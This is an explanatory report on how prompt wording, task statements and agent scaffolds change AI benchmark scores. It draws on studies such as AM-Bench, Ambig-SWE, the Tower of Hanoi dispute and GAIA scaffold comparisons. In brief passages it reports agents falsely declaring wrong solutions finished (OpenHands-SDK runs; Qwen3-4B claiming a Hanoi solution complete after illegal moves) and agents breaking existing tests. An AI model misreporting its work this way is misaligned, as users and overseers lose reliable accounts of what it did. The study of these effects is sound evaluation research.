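| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32b | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions barely lowered most of these models' scores, which agrees with Hua and colleagues. GPT-5 was the exception, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with very little reasoning, and many users would run it with more. Romanou and colleagues also note that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. Changes to individual words lowered the scores of every model, including the newest. It is debatable whether a misspelled word is still the same information for a system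 that reads in tokens, although human and machine checks found that 99.8% of the altered questions kept everything essential.

Written reasoning doesn't eliminate the losses caused by changes to words. It reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from such changes by only 0.4 points, from 2.8 to 2.4. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* reports that typing errors cut GPT-4o's accuracy on a mathematics test from 90% to 70%, even when the model reasoned step by step.

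The evidence on how model size affects sensitivity to wording and format is mixed. *dQwen3.5* (2026) replaced the unusual markers around the code in a programming benchmark with standard Python code-block markers. One version of its smallest model gained 6 points, while the largest models lost slightly. But *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tested models that score recorded behaviour against an instruction, found that larger models in a family tended to be more sensitive to paraphrase. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more robust in that test but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less robust.

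A judge can also be sensitive to its prompt, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out in reply to Hua and colleagues. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models choose the better of two responses, using two versions of the judging prompt. One model chose the same response under both versions for 8 of 10 questions, and the other did so for 7 of 10. The sample is tiny, and the prompts differed in more than form because one included step-by-step instructions. Choosing the better of two responses is also harder than checking an answer against a known solution. For that simpler task, Hua and colleagues got nearly the same scores from two judges, and *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found that a judge's agreement with people varied little across prompts.

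In Epoch AI's GPQA-Diamond test, gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80%, and the differences weren't statistically significant. This fits the view that wording matters little for recent reasoning models on simple questions. Epoch AI also compared the settings of four benchmark libraries. EleutherAI's library uses a prompt with an instruction to think step by step and a temperature of 0. OpenAI's simple-evals includes a similar instruction but also specifies the form of the last line, and its temperature is 0.5. Groq's openbench uses most of the simple-evals prompt but leaves out the instruction to think. OpenAI's gpt-oss library prompts only for a final letter, at a temperature of 1. Since wording, instructions and temperature all differ, a score gap between two libraries couldn't be attributed to any one of these settings. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using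 them anyway* repeated Epoch AI's range without mentioning the lack of statistical significance.

Paraphrase may matter more when the model has to act. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task and divided the accuracy under the paraphrases by the original accuracy, so a model that falls from 60% to 54% gets 0.9. Many models were still susceptible to rewording, and the newest were only modestly better. Most handled simulated tool failures well, though one might expect those to be harder. Any ratio above 1 counts as 1, so chance losses lower a model's score but chance gains can't raise it, which matters with only 26 customer-service tasks.

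### Common advice about prompts

Guides to prompting often recommend a structured layout, courtesy, or telling the model that it is an expert. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested layout on recent models. Two preregistered predictions both implied that ordinary prose would do worst, but neither held. Prose was the best layout for Claude Sonnet 5 with 256,000 tokens of context. Plain layout was the best for the same model with 512,000 tokens but the worst for Claude Haiku with 128,000.

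Courtesy seems to matter little for accuracy, although the evidence is old. In 2024, researchers at the University of Southern California tested greetings, thanks, offers of money and several output formats on 11 tasks. According to the article *To Howdy or Not to Howdy, That Is the Question* from the university's Information Sciences Institute, greetings and thanks changed some answers, but promising or refusing a $1,000 tip made minimal difference to performance. No variation was best for every task, and specifying no output format gave the highest overall accuracy, by one percentage point.

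Tone can also affect the length of an answer. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that impolite prompts led to longer outputs, and estimated the extra revenue from those tokens at $369,000 a day. Longer outputs could eventually cause an agent with a token limit to run out of tokens before it finishes its task.

The effect of emotional appeals may depend on the kind of task. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that emotional stories in the prompt had little influence on decisions governed by explicit rules, and contrasts this with other researchers' finding that models were easy to sway on open-ended judgements. In Romanou and colleagues' experiment, the worst added persona, emotional phrase or explanation lowered Llama3.1-8b's score by about 15 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by less than 2. They report these additions as one group, so the result doesn't isolate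 the effect of "you are an expert", and it isn't a test of threats.

### Summarising scores from many prompts

An evaluator who runs several prompts has to decide what to report. Suppose two models take the same test with three equivalent prompts. The percentage scores below are invented.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean | Maximum | Minimum | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 62 | 38 | 60 | 80 | 38 | 42 |
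| Model B | 66 | 64 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 62 | 4 |

Model A leads by 14 points on the maximum, but Model B leads by 4 on the mean and 24 on the minimum. An evaluator who used only prompt 1 would have reported a clear lead for A, while one who used only prompt 3 would have reported a much larger lead for B.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend choosing the summary figure to suit its purpose. The maximum suits a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product and can pick the best prompt for each model, provided they confirm the choice on new examples. The maximum is also the closest of these figures to capability, in the sense of the best result in any suitable setup. The mean suits a model that many people will prompt in their own words. For a platform with many uses, Mizrahi and colleagues propose a combined score, which multiplies the maximum by one minus the gap between maximum and mean.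 Model A gets 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 and Model B gets 0.66 × 0.98 ≈ 0.65, so they nearly tie even though Model A has a much higher maximum and a much larger gap.

The lowest score across prompts shows what an unlucky user would get. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a study in which the worst prompt for Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4%, about 45 points below the best. The spread shows how far a score from one arbitrary prompt might mislead. Sclar and colleagues recommend that researchers report the range of scores whenever they compare models.

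Three prompts aren't enough to establish the difference in means. If they are a random draw from the ways people might phrase the task, the differences between A and B (14, −2 and −24 points) have a mean of −4 and a standard error of 11. More test questions wouldn't help much, since most of this uncertainty comes from the prompts.

An evaluation can cover more prompts without more model runs. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues picked a random paraphrase for each example, so one pass through the test gave an estimate of the mean over all the paraphrases. They also found that leaving in the faulty paraphrases hardly changed the rankings, so most of the manual checking could be skipped. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues got similar results from 12 templates and from more than 100.

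## What the agent is told about the task

Adding or removing facts in a prompt can change an agent's score much more than rewording the same facts. The change is also harder to interpret, because an extra sentence may clear up a misunderstanding or may give the agent part of the solution.

### From clarification to help

The evaluator of the median function could add any of these sentences to the task statement.

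| Added sentence | Kind of information |
|---|---|
| The function should return the median of any non-empty list. | Goal |
| Leave the corrected code in stats.py. | Form of the answer |
| Hidden tests will check the values it returns. | Scoring rule |
| You can run at most 20 commands. | Budget |
| Here is a fault in another function, with its repair. | Worked example |
| Write some tests before you edit anything. | Advice on method |
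| First work out which lists fail, then find the line responsible. | Subtasks |
| The fault affects lists of even length. | Hint |

Roughly, a sentence in the prompt is clarification if it describes what is wanted, and help if it describes how to get it. The goal, the form of the answer and the scoring rule are clarification. An agent that fails without them may have solved a different problem from the one the evaluator intended, so its failure is weak evidence of inability. The worked example, the advice, the subtasks and the hint are help, and success with them is weaker evidence of ability than success without them. The command limit describes the conditions of the work, so it fits neither category, but it can still affect what the agent does. An agent that knows it has two commands left can submit what it has instead of starting another round of checks.

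The test doesn't settle every case. "The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 should be 2.5" describes what is wanted, but an agent that reads it no longer has to discover which lists fail. That is harmless if the task is to write the function from scratch, but if the task is to diagnose a faulty function, half of it is already done. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the task should measure before deciding which sentences count as help. In some tests, even stating the goal would be help. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, comes without instructions because finding out what to do is part of the test.

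### Task statements with parts missing

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse agents perform when the task statement is incomplete. It adapted 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, and used seven versions of each. One version was complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context (which inputs and sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent may access or change) were either ambiguous or missing. For example, the complete version of one task asked for a line count, the version with an ambiguous goal asked for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal named the file but not what to produce. Five models, each in four scaffolds, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The scorer judged every run against the complete version, including rules the agent had never seen. The table gives percentages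 of runs.

| Version | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

When the task statement left out the constraints, agents finished the task as often as before, but no run counted as a success. This shows that agents rarely guess unstated rules, not that they can't follow rules, since they followed them almost every time when the statement included them. Guessing unstated rules might matter to a company whose staff write hasty requests, but it is separate from the ability to do the task.

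The order of the models changed too. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete statements but the two lowest average rates with incomplete ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro was last with complete statements and first when the goal was missing. Incomplete statements were harder partly because nobody answered agents that sensibly stopped to ask a question, so those runs usually failed. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, assuming that every answer supplied all the missing information and the agent then did as well as with the complete statement. They estimate a gain of only about 3 percentage points when constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about them.

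Scores on software tasks also depend on what the agent is told. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 fault reports in SWE-bench Verified. It tested six models with the full report, with the short one, and with the short one plus an instruction to question a simulated user who had the full report. Every model did significantly better when it asked questions than with the short report alone, and significantly better still with the full report. Asking questions brought Claude Sonnet 4 to 89% of its full-report score and Llama 3.1 70B to 54%.

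The short reports probably left out some information that helps an agent solve the problem, not just information that defines it. They contained fewer code snippets and error messages than vague reports by real users, and an error message can show where to look as well as what is wrong. Vijayvargiya and colleagues similarly divide the simulated user's answers into informational ones, which describe the expected behaviour or the error, and navigational ones, which name the files to change. An agent could find those files itself. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the tasks on which it obtained file locations and 38% of the others. But it obtained them on only 9% of the tasks and chose when to ask, so the two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when it had the locations, and often searched for the files anyway.

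Agents also had to be willing to ask, so an instruction that contained no facts about the task could still affect which facts they obtained. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the short reports when the prompt said only that it could ask if anything was unclear. That share fell to 18% when the prompt described questions as critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under either instruction.

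### The Tower of Hanoi, asked for in two ways

The form of the answer may look like the most innocent item to specify, but a dispute in 2025 turned largely on it. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes on the first peg. The player has to transfer the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 discs on top of it. The minimum number of moves M(n) is therefore

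$$M(n)=2M(n-1)+1=2^n-1,$$

which is 7 for three discs, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave models the rules of the Tower of Hanoi, a solved example with three discs and an instruction to return the complete list of moves. The models could use up to 64,000 tokens but no tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect with five discs, but its accuracy collapsed to near zero with more. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18% of attempts with eight discs and almost never with nine. Near the point of collapse, models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that reasoning models don't develop problem-solving skills that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

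In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) asked instead for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models had very high accuracy and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for a precise accuracy figure. Writing out the full list of moves would take roughly 328,000 tokens at about 10 tokens per move, five times the limit in the Apple experiment.

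Token limits don't explain the failures at eight and nine discs, however. A list for eight discs takes about 2,550 tokens, and even twelve discs need only about 41,000. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports no truncated answers on the puzzle with a limit of 30,000 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. In another person's rerun, a model's output included a statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". If this misjudgment were the whole explanation, stating the budget in the prompt should largely solve the problem. But Shojaee and colleagues reply that the lists go wrong long before they end. With eight discs, the first wrong move came around move 40, which looks like a mistake rather than a decision to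 save space.

Writing the list tests whether a model can carry out hundreds of simple steps without a slip, while writing the function tests whether it knows or can work out the recursive method and express it in code. A function for fifteen discs is hardly more difficult to write than one for five, because the number is only an input and the computer that runs the program makes all the moves. The method is also famous, and Shojaee and colleagues think that standard programs for it are probably in the training data. By wording alone, "Output a Lua function" would count as clarification, because it describes what is wanted, but it replaces the task with another one. Lawsen's result is good evidence that the models knew the method, but it doesn't show that they could have written out the moves themselves. The Apple result doesn't show that they failed to understand the method.

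Shojaee and colleagues also put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of discs, as one would expect if the difficulty was in carrying out the steps. The same thing happened with a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers, so prior knowledge of the Hanoi method can't be the only reason the algorithm didn't help.

A different kind of help worked better in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The model received the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, and a program took a vote among several answers at every step. Individual answers were still sometimes wrong, and one step took 18 votes. The million steps in the title are the 1,048,575 moves needed for 20 discs. The success should be credited to both the model and the procedure that broke up the work and corrected the model's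 errors.

Two other puzzles in the Apple study had flawed task statements. Lawsen points out that the prompt for a puzzle about rearranging blocks asked for the shortest solution, although the scorer accepted any valid one. A model that took the prompt literally was therefore attempting a much harder problem than necessary. A river-crossing puzzle had no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, as both Lawsen and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) note. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted that analysis to smaller cases and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

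### How an early misreading spreads

A small, constant error rate can produce a collapse like the one in the Tower of Hanoi. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all the moves for n discs are right with probability p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. DeepSeek-R1's 18% with eight discs corresponds to a p of about 99.3%. The same p gives 43% with seven discs, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten, since each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs and failed before move 50 with twelve, which one wouldn't expect if every move carried the same risk.

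A vague task statement, like a confusing tool message, can lower an agent's reliability at every step. For example, an agent might choose a suitable action 99.5% of the time with a clear statement and 98% with a vague one.

| Steps in the task | Success with the clear statement | Success with the vague statement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 95% | 82% | 13 |
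| 50 | 78% | 36% | 41 |
| 200 | 37% | 2% | 35 |

The difference grows with task length at first, then shrinks in very long tasks only because both agents usually fail. The calculation assumes that the missing information matters at every step, that the errors are independent, and that the agent can't undo them.

One misreading of the goal usually leads to others. If the agent decides at the start to rewrite stats.py from scratch, that decision stays in its context and shapes its later actions. A transcript in *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an extreme example of a persistent error. While writing out a Tower of Hanoi solution for seven discs, Qwen3-4B made an illegal move at step 23, continued with invalid moves, and stated at move 63 that all the discs were in place, although seven discs need at least 127 moves. The model wrote the whole list in one answer, so it got no feedback that the move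 was illegal.

A vague task statement does more damage in longer tasks when later steps keep raising new decisions that depend on the missing fact. If it misleads the agent only at the start, in a fifth of runs, the agent loses a fifth of its successes however long the task is. A longer run can even help if the agent can notice its mistake and has enough budget left to start again. With a 10% chance of noticing at each step, only 12% of misreadings go unnoticed for 20 steps.

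### Subtasks on a security benchmark

Dividing a long task into parts should limit the effect of a mistake, since the agent can see from each part what to look for next. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cybench* on 40 tasks from four security competitions. They split each task into questions with checkable answers, ending with the original goal. The agent received only the goal in unguided runs and the questions in order in guided runs. A guided run counted as a success if the agent answered the final question.

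With a single attempt per task, guidance raised the scores of four models, lowered those of three and left one unchanged. Llama 3.1 405B gained the most, rising by three tasks, from 7.5% to 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by one task, from 17.5% to 15%. Across all eight models, total successes rose from 31 to 35 out of 320, too small a difference to establish any benefit.

The results were more favourable when Zhang and colleagues gave the two strongest models three attempts in each of four scaffolds and kept the best. Guidance raised the score in six of the eight combinations of model and scaffold and lowered it in none, and the average rose from 16% to 20%. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but with guidance Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken just over two hours.

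Besides having more information, a guided agent had more steps on any task with more than three questions, since it got 5 steps per question while an unguided agent got 15 for the whole task. Guidance may also hinder an agent, because it commits the agent to one route and allows only one answer per question. Most of the tasks were far too hard for these 2024 models, which limited how much subtasks could help.

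The questions also measure partial progress that the final scores miss. OpenAI's o1-preview reached the final goal in only 10% of guided tasks but answered 47% of the questions, the highest share of any model.

### From suggested reading to required steps

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared offering an agent advice on method with requiring it to follow that advice. The agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code scaffold, had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. A fixed program trained the model on the chosen examples and returned its average score on eight benchmarks. The agent could then revise its choice, for ten rounds in all. The model scored 28.8 before training on any of the examples and 37.1 after training on the whole pool.

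Kang and colleagues wrote five sets of instructions, which they call scaffolds, although the sets differ mainly in what the agent reads and must do. The open prompt described only the task and the working loop. Two versions added optional guidance, either a list of possible strategies or summaries of research papers. The last two imposed steps. One required the agent to justify every change with an observation, a hypothesis and concrete evidence. The other required it to choose a published method in every round, explain why it applied, adapt it to the data and implement it.

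| Instructions | Rounds that tried a new kind of strategy | Rounds based on concrete evidence | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | 27% | 57% | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Optional list of strategies | 43% | 51% | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Optional research papers | 38% | 70% | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Required evidence | 34% | 91% | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Required adaptation of papers | 67% | 100% | 34.0 | 34.9 |

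With the open prompt, the agent mostly adjusted the proportions of examples from different sources. With the optional guidance, it mentioned a wider range of ideas but still tended to carry out the least demanding version of them. When it had to adapt published methods, it tried several that failed before finding a good one. That method chose the examples on which the model made the largest errors, then discarded the most extreme of these as probable noise. It scored 34.9, higher than two published methods that used ten times as many examples.

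The evidence that the instruction changed the agent's behavior is stronger than the evidence that it raised scores. Scores varied by about 0.8 points across sessions that required the agent to adapt papers, so their mean advantage of 0.3 over the open prompt could easily be chance. A session's best round is also partly luck, like the best score from several prompts. Ten random selections averaged 31.9, but the best of them scored 32.5. The behavior figures have a different weakness, which is that Claude Opus 4.7 both ran the agent and assigned the labels.

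Requiring evidence made the agent's reasoning look better but its results worse, so stricter instructions aren't always more effective. Kang and colleagues also caution that the binding versions combined several elements, including record-keeping and rules about varying the strategy, and that the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Still, access to research papers alone didn't improve the score, and the best result came when the agent had to use them. That result is evidence that the agent can adapt a published method when told to, but not that it would do so unprompted.

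## How the scaffold changes the score

Kang and colleagues got an agent to follow certain steps by writing them into its instructions. A scaffold can also enforce such steps in code, for example by withholding all tools until the model has written a plan. To measure how much the scaffold affects the score, researchers run the same model on the same tasks in several scaffolds. Scores differed by more than 20 percentage points in some of these experiments and hardly at all in others.

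### Three common designs

The run on the median function followed the reason-and-act loop, or ReAct, in which the model writes its reasoning, calls a tool and receives the result before it acts again. The loop makes it easy to recover from an error that produces a message, because the message is part of the next input, but it doesn't help with errors that produce none. For example, a model that tests its repair only on lists of odd length will get correct output and stop, even if the function still fails on lists of even length.

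A planner-then-executor scaffold first calls the model without tools, so it can only write a plan. For the median function, the plan might be to read the file, try lists of several lengths, correct the fault and test again. The scaffold then puts the plan into a new prompt, and the model carries it out with tools. Planning first can make the model include a step, such as testing several lengths, that it might skip once it starts editing the code. But the planner hasn't seen the file, so it may plan for the wrong fault, and the executor then has to detect the mistake and depart from the plan. Requirements in the first prompt can also be missing from the second. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, guarded against this by telling the planner to restate the required answer format.

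In a planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model can play all three roles in turn. The planner writes a short list of steps, the actor carries them out and submits an answer, and the rater decides whether the answer is correct. If the rater rejects it, the planner revises the plan and the cycle repeats. The rater might flag that the actor never tried a list of even length. But it doesn't have the right answer, so it can approve a wrong repair or reject a correct one. The planner and rater also add two calls per cycle that do no work on the file.

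Starting a new prompt partway through can reduce the number of tokens processed. Suppose, as before, the opening messages take 500 tokens and each step takes another 500, so twenty calls in one loop process 105,000 tokens. If the scaffold starts afresh after ten calls and passes on a 500-token summary, the total falls to 60,000, plus the tokens used to write the summary, but the model no longer has access to anything the summary left out.

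Scaffolds with the same basic loop can differ in many ways. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding agents by their source code, counts no tools in Aider and 35 in SWE-agent. The user determines the next step in Aider, the program does in AutoCodeRover, and the model does in OpenHands. A model that performs well when a user picks the relevant files may struggle when it has to find them itself.

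A score depends less on the model when the scaffold does more of the work. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares scaffolds that leave different amounts of the work to the model. When the scaffold performed every critical step, all differences between models disappeared. When the model did everything, the differences appeared, but the weakest models' scores mixed wrong decisions after a fault with failures at the mechanical job of writing out the cleaned records.

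Small additions to the scaffold can also change the score. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that repaired software but saved their changes in a way that left the submission empty. Adding a step that checked the submission before the agent finished raised the pass rate by over 2%.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace ran the most systematic comparison of the three scaffold designs, using 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions from GAIA. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps, and a program checks the short final answers. Five models attempted every question three times in each scaffold, for a total of 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished without a technical error. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data.

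The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2. The figures in brackets exclude attempts that ended in a technical failure that affected only the Claude models. The last column gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner then executor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 (50.7) | 22.5 (24.5) | 20 (26) |
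| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 (74.4) | 59.7 (71.0) | 10 (22) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 (83.7) | 65.5 (82.4) | 14 (28) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 |

Starace predicted that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more at Level 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a gap of 23. The largest gap in the study was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 at Level 2. By the bracketed figures, a different model leads in each column: GPT-5.5 with ReAct, Claude Opus 4.7 with the rater, and Gemini with the single plan. Some of these leads are small enough to be due to chance, but an evaluator who ran only one scaffold would not have seen how easily the order changes.

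Another prediction was that the planner-actor-rater scaffold would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2 it clearly beat ReAct for Haiku and Opus, and also for Sonnet when failed attempts were excluded. Its advantages of 6 points for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. Starace concludes that the benefit depends on the model's family rather than its strength. The evidence for this is weak because Claude was the only family with more than one model in the study.

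Starace also expected planning to help most on questions with attached documents, but found no support for this. Only 16 questions had attachments, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already scored 100% with ReAct on the Level 2 ones, so planning could not raise their scores there.

At Level 2, ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. They also wrote more and took longer. In attempts with at least one tool error, ReAct agents reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. This may be because a rater catches the consequences of an error and a written plan remains usable after a failed step, but Starace tested neither explanation.

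### Different tools and failed calls

The ReAct agents used a web browser that kept its state between calls, while the agents in the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the loop and the tools together. The browser may also explain some of the extra tool calls, since an agent has to open and move through pages that a search tool could summarise at once.

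Only the two planning scaffolds had the same tools. Opus's Level 2 scores with these two scaffolds differed by 4 points, or by 1 without the failed attempts. Sonnet's and GPT-5.5's scores also differed by 4 points or less, and chance could explain all three differences. However, Gemini scored 11 points higher with a single plan than with a rater, and Haiku scored at least 20 points lower. How the work is organised can therefore have a large effect on scores, in opposite directions for different models. Opus had the largest gap, at 28 points, but there is no good evidence that organisation affected its score, and the tools may account for most of the gap.

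The technical failure adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic's service began to return an error code that the evaluation software didn't recognise, which usually ended the attempt. At Level 2, this happened in 43 of Opus's 258 attempts with the rater and in none with ReAct. The 14-point gap counts these 43 as wrong and is probably too low, since some would have succeeded. Leaving them out gives a gap of 28 points, but this assumes that Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest. The error occurred after context compaction had removed earlier web addresses, so it probably affected longer runs, which tend to be on harder questions. If the 43 attempts had succeeded at Opus's ReAct rate of 56%, the gap would be 23 points.

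Starace also turned off every model's reasoning mode, departing from the registered plan, because costs in pilot runs had been unpredictable. A model that reasons at length before each action may benefit less from a separate planning call, so the gaps might be smaller in ordinary use. Finally, the answers to these GAIA questions are public and may have been in some models' training data. Memorised answers would raise a model's score in every scaffold, which would tend to hide the scaffold's effect.

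### Similar scores at different cost

The experiment by Vats and Golev, in which pass rates differed by at most 8 points, also measured the number of tokens used per solved task. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in the open-source scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. The system prompts were nearly identical, and every run had a 15-minute limit. They divided all the tokens a scaffold used, including those in failed runs, by the number of tasks it solved.

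| Scaffold | Pass rate, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Pass rate, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although its runs had only slightly more turns. This ratio is probably too high, because Goose's total may leave out much of the text that the model reread. With Qwen, that total comes to about 13,500 tokens per attempted task, or 750 per turn. A scaffold that resends its instructions and the growing record on every call would normally need far more. Vats and Golev used the total that Goose reports. They list differences in counting among the possible causes, but consider the ratio robust. They counted input, output and reused text in the same way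 for the other two scaffolds, and the ratio between those two is 1.4 for Qwen and 1.8 for MiniMax.

The scaffolds also failed in different ways. OpenHands-SDK agents declared a wrong solution finished in 14 of 100 runs, while Goose and OpenCode agents never did, and this held for both models. A user of OpenHands-SDK would have to check its claims of success more carefully. Scaffolds with similar average scores can also differ on particular kinds of task. On the eight tasks that required a new program, OpenHands-SDK succeeded 69% of the time and the other two 38%, but with so few tasks this could easily be a coincidence.

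In a larger experiment, accuracy also barely changed with the scaffold for two of three open models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on 642 software tasks in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. In mini-SWE-agent the model can only type commands, each with a 30-second limit, while Pi and OpenCode add special tools for reading, searching and editing files. GLM-5.3 solved between 95.6% and 96.6% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Inkling, the weakest of the three, ranged from 84.1% with Pi to 91.6% with OpenCode.

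The scaffold's effect on token use also depended on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, whereas GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold. These results and the comparison of OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK suggest that competent general-purpose scaffolds often differ in token use by a factor of up to two.

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved nearly all the tasks, which left little room for a scaffold to make a difference. Dan and colleagues also report results for the 51 hardest tasks, where Inkling solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode, a difference of 22 percentage points. Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 of these tasks, depending on the scaffold, and GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44. GLM-5.3's results therefore varied little even on tasks it didn't always solve, so its high average alone can't explain the small differences between its scores.

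A scaffold may affect an agent's other behavior even if it leaves the pass rate unchanged. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of successive requests on the same software project and counted how often they broke tests that should have kept passing. GLM-5.3-Flash broke such tests in 26% of the chains with mini-SWE-agent and in 36% to 62% with three other scaffolds. It was the only one of the four models with this increase, so the effect depended on the combination of model and scaffold.

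### Larger gaps on software repair

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a test. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

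Reported scores for older models vary even more across sources. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), lists GPT-4o at 23.2% with SWE-agent and 38.8% with Agentless, which runs a fixed sequence of steps instead of an open loop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%. These figures come from separate teams, so the scaffold may not be the only thing that differed. Adding features didn't reliably improve results, and a minimal scaffold with well-chosen tools scored close to much more elaborate ones.

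The total score doesn't show whether two scaffolds succeed on the same tasks. Hao and colleagues compared five scaffolds around GPT-4o on 300 software faults. The best scaffold solved 147, and the others solved between 102 and 119. Together they solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that the same model can solve the 37 faults that the best scaffold missed but another solved, and that a model can solve different sets of problems with different scaffolds.

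Part of this pattern would appear even if the scaffolds didn't differ. When Qin and colleagues ran base models repeatedly in a single setup, the models solved far more tasks in at least one run than in every run. Five runs of GPT-4o in the best scaffold would likewise have solved more than 147 faults between them, and perhaps as many as 184. Hao and colleagues don't compare the five scaffolds with five runs of the best one, so their figures can't separate the effect of the scaffold from chance. The best scaffold's 28-fault lead over the next one is better evidence of a scaffold effect, since chance would rarely produce a lead that large.

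### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

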